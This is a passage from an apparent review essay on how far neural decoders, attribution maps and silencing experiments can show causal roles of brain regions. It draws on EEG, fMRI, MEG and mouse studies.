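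Their example is a thermostat that controls a heater through a wire. In one design, the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current toggles the heater between on and off. We can't determine which design we have by measuring the current, so we can't determine how the heater responds to it. An analyst might also accurately decode the room's temperature from the length of the wire, since metal expands as it warms, even though the wire's length has no effect on the heater.

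Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use a similar argument to reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if we can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Their best evidence comes from the visual system, where neuroscientists know independently what many regions do. Most neurons in area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex (V1). Yet fMRI decoders predict direction more accurately from V1. One study reported an accuracy of 86% there and 65% in MT+. A later study found a slight bias in how V1 responds to different directions. MT+ lacks this bias, which could explain the difference. The decoder's accuracy would then reflect the bias more than the region's role in seeing motion.

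Ritchie and colleagues call classifiers informationally greedy because they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. This applies to simple linear classifiers as well, which many researchers trust because a neuron can also add up weighted inputs.

Relating a decoder's results to behaviour can help show which information the brain uses, but the evidence is not conclusive. In a study of shape recognition, an fMRI decoder could classify the shape's category from activity in early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly. From the lateral occipital complex, a region further along the visual pathway, it could do so only when the person answered correctly. This suggests that the person's answer depended on the lateral occipital signal. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that information in a region can correlate with behaviour without being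 in a form the rest of the brain can use.

One recommended approach is to start from a psychological model of how people make the decision. In one such model, people answer faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two categories. Two studies with fMRI and MEG found that people also answered faster when their brain activity was further from a classifier's boundary. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because it tests a prediction about how the brain uses the activity. But a common cause, such as alertness, could still explain the result by making responses faster and brain signals clearer at the same time.

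### What successful decoding does establish

Decoding is still useful for studying the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas defend it as a good test of whether a region contains information about a stimulus. Combining channels makes a decoder sensitive, and researchers also test it on new data. A decoder that makes wrong assumptions about the data will usually perform worse on this test, which makes researchers less likely to report information that isn't there. This protection requires the new data to be independent of the training data, and in the experiments with blocks of images it was not.

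If the same images appear in both the training and test data, we can also conclude less about the region from a decoder's success. A decoder that only has to distinguish a single photograph of a cat from a single photograph of a dog should work even on signals from the retina, because the two photographs produce different patterns of light there. Even a decoder that succeeds with photographs of other cats and dogs could be using the shape of the ears or eyes.

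Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that if a linear decoder works, a downstream neuron with access to enough of the pattern could read out the information. Ritchie and colleagues reply, in effect, that this doesn't show that any neuron does so. Both points are right, and they are compatible. But the first argument is weaker for the deep networks discussed here, because a deep network can perform transformations far beyond those of a single neuron, and no neuron receives the voltages of 60 scalp electrodes as its input.

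A decoder's output also does not reveal the format in which the brain stores information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which numbers were encoded in binary, but a model based on their decimal features still decoded them. Each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number, so a model can learn the translation. Semenkov and colleagues' speech decoder produces the vectors of wav2vec 2.0, an artificial speech model. Its success shows that the MEG signals are related to those vectors, but the brain may divide speech into different features.

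### Rules for causes and effects

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out what decoding models imply about cause and effect, and compared them with encoding models, which predict brain activity from the experimental condition. The features in their analysis can be any measurements of brain activity, such as alpha power in one region.

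- A feature is relevant for encoding if, on its own, it is statistically related to the condition.
- A feature is relevant for decoding if it is still related to the condition once all the other features are known. Leaving it out would then make the best possible decoder worse.

Relevance for decoding is a stricter condition than reliance. If two channels are identical, a network may rely on one even though it could do just as well with the other. Its attribution map would then mark a channel that is not relevant under these rules.

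#### When the stimulus comes first

If the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, brain activity can't have influenced the choice, and nothing else can have influenced both. A feature of that activity is therefore an effect of the stimulus if the two are related, and not otherwise. An encoding model in this kind of experiment is the only model that, on its own, gives a clear causal answer for every feature.

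A decoding model alone gives no such answer. Suppose a person hears one of two tones, S = +1 or S = −1. The auditory cortex responds to the tone, but its activity also depends on a second region that regulates alertness:

X₁ = S + X₂.

The activity X₂ of the alertness region varies from trial to trial with mean 0 and variance 1 for both tones. If X₂ is normally distributed, a decoder given only X₁ identifies the tone in 84% of trials. A decoder given both X₁ and X₂ can compute X₁ − X₂ = S and is always right. The alertness region is therefore relevant for decoding, and an attribution map of this second decoder would mark it. But the tone has no effect on the region's activity, so a decoder given only X₂ would have to guess.

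The arithmetic is the same as in the heartbeat example, but X₂ is now brain activity that influences the auditory cortex. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a feature provides "brain state context". An earlier paper had called it a confound, but they object to that term because the feature can reveal something about how brain regions interact. However, the recordings alone can't show whether X₂ influences X₁. Suppose a third, unmeasured region H drives both of the others, so that X₁ = S + H and X₂ = H. The recordings would look exactly the same. Raising X₂ by 3 through stimulation would raise X₁ by 3 in the original case but leave X₁ unchanged in this one.

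A map may also err in the opposite way, by leaving out a region that responds to every tone. If the tone affects X₁, and X₁ in turn affects X₂, then X₂ is an effect of the tone, but it adds no information about the tone once a decoder has X₁.

#### When the activity precedes a response

Suppose the decoder uses brain activity recorded before a movement to predict which hand a person will move. The movement can't have caused the earlier activity, but a hidden process may have caused both, because the experimenter can't randomize the person's decision. The only firm conclusion an encoding model supports here is that a feature unrelated to the movement is not a cause of it. A feature that is related to the movement is only a possible cause. A decoding model alone is again inconclusive.

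Using both kinds of model on the same data gives some further results.

| Relevant for encoding? | Relevant for decoding? | Stimulus comes first | Activity precedes the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | not tested | effect of the stimulus | possible cause |
| no | not tested | not an effect | not a cause |
| not tested | yes or no | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| yes | yes | effect, direct or indirect | possible cause |
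| yes | no | indirect effect | not a direct cause |
| no | yes | brain state context | brain state context |
| no | no | neither effect nor context | neither cause nor context |

An attribution map without an encoding analysis belongs at best in the third row, as do LaBraM's maps for arousal. An experiment on imagined movement belongs in the stimulus column, not the response column, if an arrow tells people which hand to imagine moving, because the arrow is a stimulus. An electrode whose signal is related to the arrow's direction then records an effect of the arrow, which may be the imagined movement or just the sight of the arrow.

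#### The rules applied to EEG

Weichwald and colleagues tried the rules on EEG from 17 people instructed on a display either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They separated the recordings into six components, each with a plausible source in the brain, and found that the alpha power of all six was related to the instruction. When they shuffled one component at a time, a classifier's accuracy fell reliably only for the components from the sensorimotor and visual cortex. They conclude that at least one of these two responded directly to the instruction, and that the other four responded only indirectly.

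"Directly" here means only that none of the other five components lies in between. The instruction still has to pass through the eyes and unmeasured parts of the brain before it reaches the sensorimotor cortex. The conclusion also treats a lack of evidence for relevance as evidence of irrelevance. Weichwald and colleagues accepted a component as irrelevant if its p-value was above 0.10. For one of the four it was 0.126, so a somewhat larger study could well have changed the result.

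The rules also depend on faithfulness, the assumption that features are statistically independent only where the causal structure requires it. Two identical features violate this assumption. Each adds nothing to decoding once the other is known, so under the rules both would count as indirect effects of the stimulus, even if the stimulus affected no other feature first. Weichwald and colleagues argue that exact violations are very unlikely in nature, but nearly identical features are normal in EEG, and with a few hundred trials they are hard to distinguish from identical ones.

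### Regions that the map leaves out

A network may use only one of several regions that carry nearly the same information, as in the fMRI comparison of attribution methods, so a blank area on its map doesn't show that the region lacks the information. The same can happen when one region is less informative than another. Suppose the target is +1 or −1 and two regions record it with independent, normally distributed noise, whose standard deviation is 0.3 in region A and 0.5 in region B. A decoder that uses only A is right in 99.96% of trials, and one that combines both is right in 99.995%. Because adding B improves accuracy so little, a network may learn to ignore it, and a faithful map will then leave it blank. Yet a decoder with access only to B would be right in 97.7% of trials.

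The remedy is to train a separate decoder on each region. This works best with fMRI or electrodes inside the skull. With EEG and MEG, the estimated activity of one region usually includes some activity from its neighbours, so a decoder may succeed in a region that has no information of its own.

If the separate decoder fails, the information may still be in the brain. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study of macaques that compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons. In the face-selective regions towards the front of the brain, the neurons strongly distinguished individual faces, but a decoder using the fMRI signal could not. Neurons that respond to different faces may be so mixed within each voxel that their differences average out.

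### Silencing parts of the brain

Animal experiments can test step 4 of the argument directly. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) showed mice striped patterns on their left and right and trained them to turn a wheel to bring the higher-contrast pattern to the centre. They imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex and tested what they could decode from each location. They could decode an upcoming movement from most of the imaged cortex shortly before it began, but they could decode the presence of a stimulus only from visual areas and a frontal area called the secondary motor cortex.

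They then used a laser to silence 52 sites, one at a time, while mice performed the task. The mice's choice of side changed only when the laser silenced the visual cortex or the secondary motor cortex. When the stimuli on both sides had equal contrast, choices shifted away from the stimulus opposite the silenced hemisphere by 35 percentage points for the visual cortex and 22 for the secondary motor cortex. The primary motor and somatosensory areas had the strongest signals of an upcoming movement, but silencing them had only minor effects on whether the mice moved.

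So decoding the upcoming movement was a poor guide to which areas the mice needed. But the more accurately the stimulus could be decoded from a site, the more silencing that site biased the choice. Decoding accuracy can therefore correlate with a causal role, but it took laser silencing to show that it did so for the stimulus and not for the movement.

Choice-related signals are also common elsewhere in the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) lists earlier findings of such signals in frontal and parietal cortex, the hippocampal formation, the striatum and several midbrain structures. A decoder could therefore predict choices from many regions that have little influence on them. According to *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, several experiments have found that silencing areas with strong decision-related activity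 can leave decisions unchanged. One reason is that areas are correlated: if area A drives the decision and area B's activity closely follows A's, both predict the decision, but silencing B does not change it.

Yet finding no effect doesn't prove that an area plays no part. Zatka-Haas and colleagues point out that another area may do the same job, or that the activity may matter only for later trials. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* also found that an initial impairment can fade. An experimenter who measured only after it had faded would wrongly conclude that the area had never mattered. Backup routes in a network cause a similar problem, but the brain can also find a new route during the experiment.

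### Comparing a speech decoder with electrical stimulation

In people, the best opportunity for such tests comes before brain surgery, when doctors electrically stimulate parts of the brain to find where this disrupts speech. *Speech decoding from a small set of spatially segregated minimally invasive intracranial EEG electrodes* (Petrosyan, Voskoboinikov and colleagues, 2022) compared the results of this mapping with the sources its decoder used.

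For each of the study's two patients, the decoder received signals from a single implanted device, a thin shaft with six contacts in one patient and a strip with eight in the other. It had to distinguish 26 words spoken aloud, plus silence. Its accuracy was 55% for the first patient and 70% for the second, compared with about 4% for guessing. The network has the same kind of interpretable first layers as the group's earlier finger-movement decoder, so the researchers could convert its weights into spatial patterns. They report that the locations of the most important sources agreed with the stimulation results and with a second mapping based on activity recorded during speech.

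This is a better kind of evidence than agreement with a textbook, because the stimulation results come from the same patients and from changing the brain rather than recording it. But there is very little of it. Only 14 contacts in total were available to the decoder, and some agreement is likely by chance. Suppose stimulation disrupted speech at one contact in the middle of each device, and we count a match if the decoder's strongest contact is that contact or one next to it. A randomly chosen contact would match with probability 3/6 in the first patient and 3/8 in the second, so both would match in 19% of cases.

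The agreement also supports a weaker conclusion than step 3 requires. It suggests that the decoder's sources lie near tissue that people need for speaking, but it doesn't show that this tissue uses the signals the decoder uses to identify words. Stimulating an area that controls the mouth can interrupt speech, whichever word the person is saying. And because the patients spoke aloud, the decoder could use signals from planning the words, moving the mouth, or hearing their own voices.

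A more demanding study would include many more contacts, including some that the decoder ignores and some that it uses but where stimulation has no effect. It could then test whether the decoder's patterns predict the effects of stimulation better than a simple measure of how active each contact is during speech. If they did not, the patterns would add nothing to the recorded activity for predicting where stimulation disrupts speech.

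### When nobody can intervene

Most EEG and MEG studies do not intervene on the brain. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, propose robustness as a partial substitute for intervention. A model built on the true causes of a target should keep working in new people and conditions, as long as these leave the causal mechanism intact. If a model stops working, either its inputs are not the causes or the researchers have chosen the wrong variables to describe the process. The second problem is a particular risk with EEG, because a single electrode records a mixture of many processes.

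The test can rule out candidates but can't confirm one, and what it can rule out depends largely on which conditions change. Adding a thousand more people would not have exposed the problem with the networks that used the brain's response to an arrow, but giving a few people spoken instructions instead of arrows might have exposed it.
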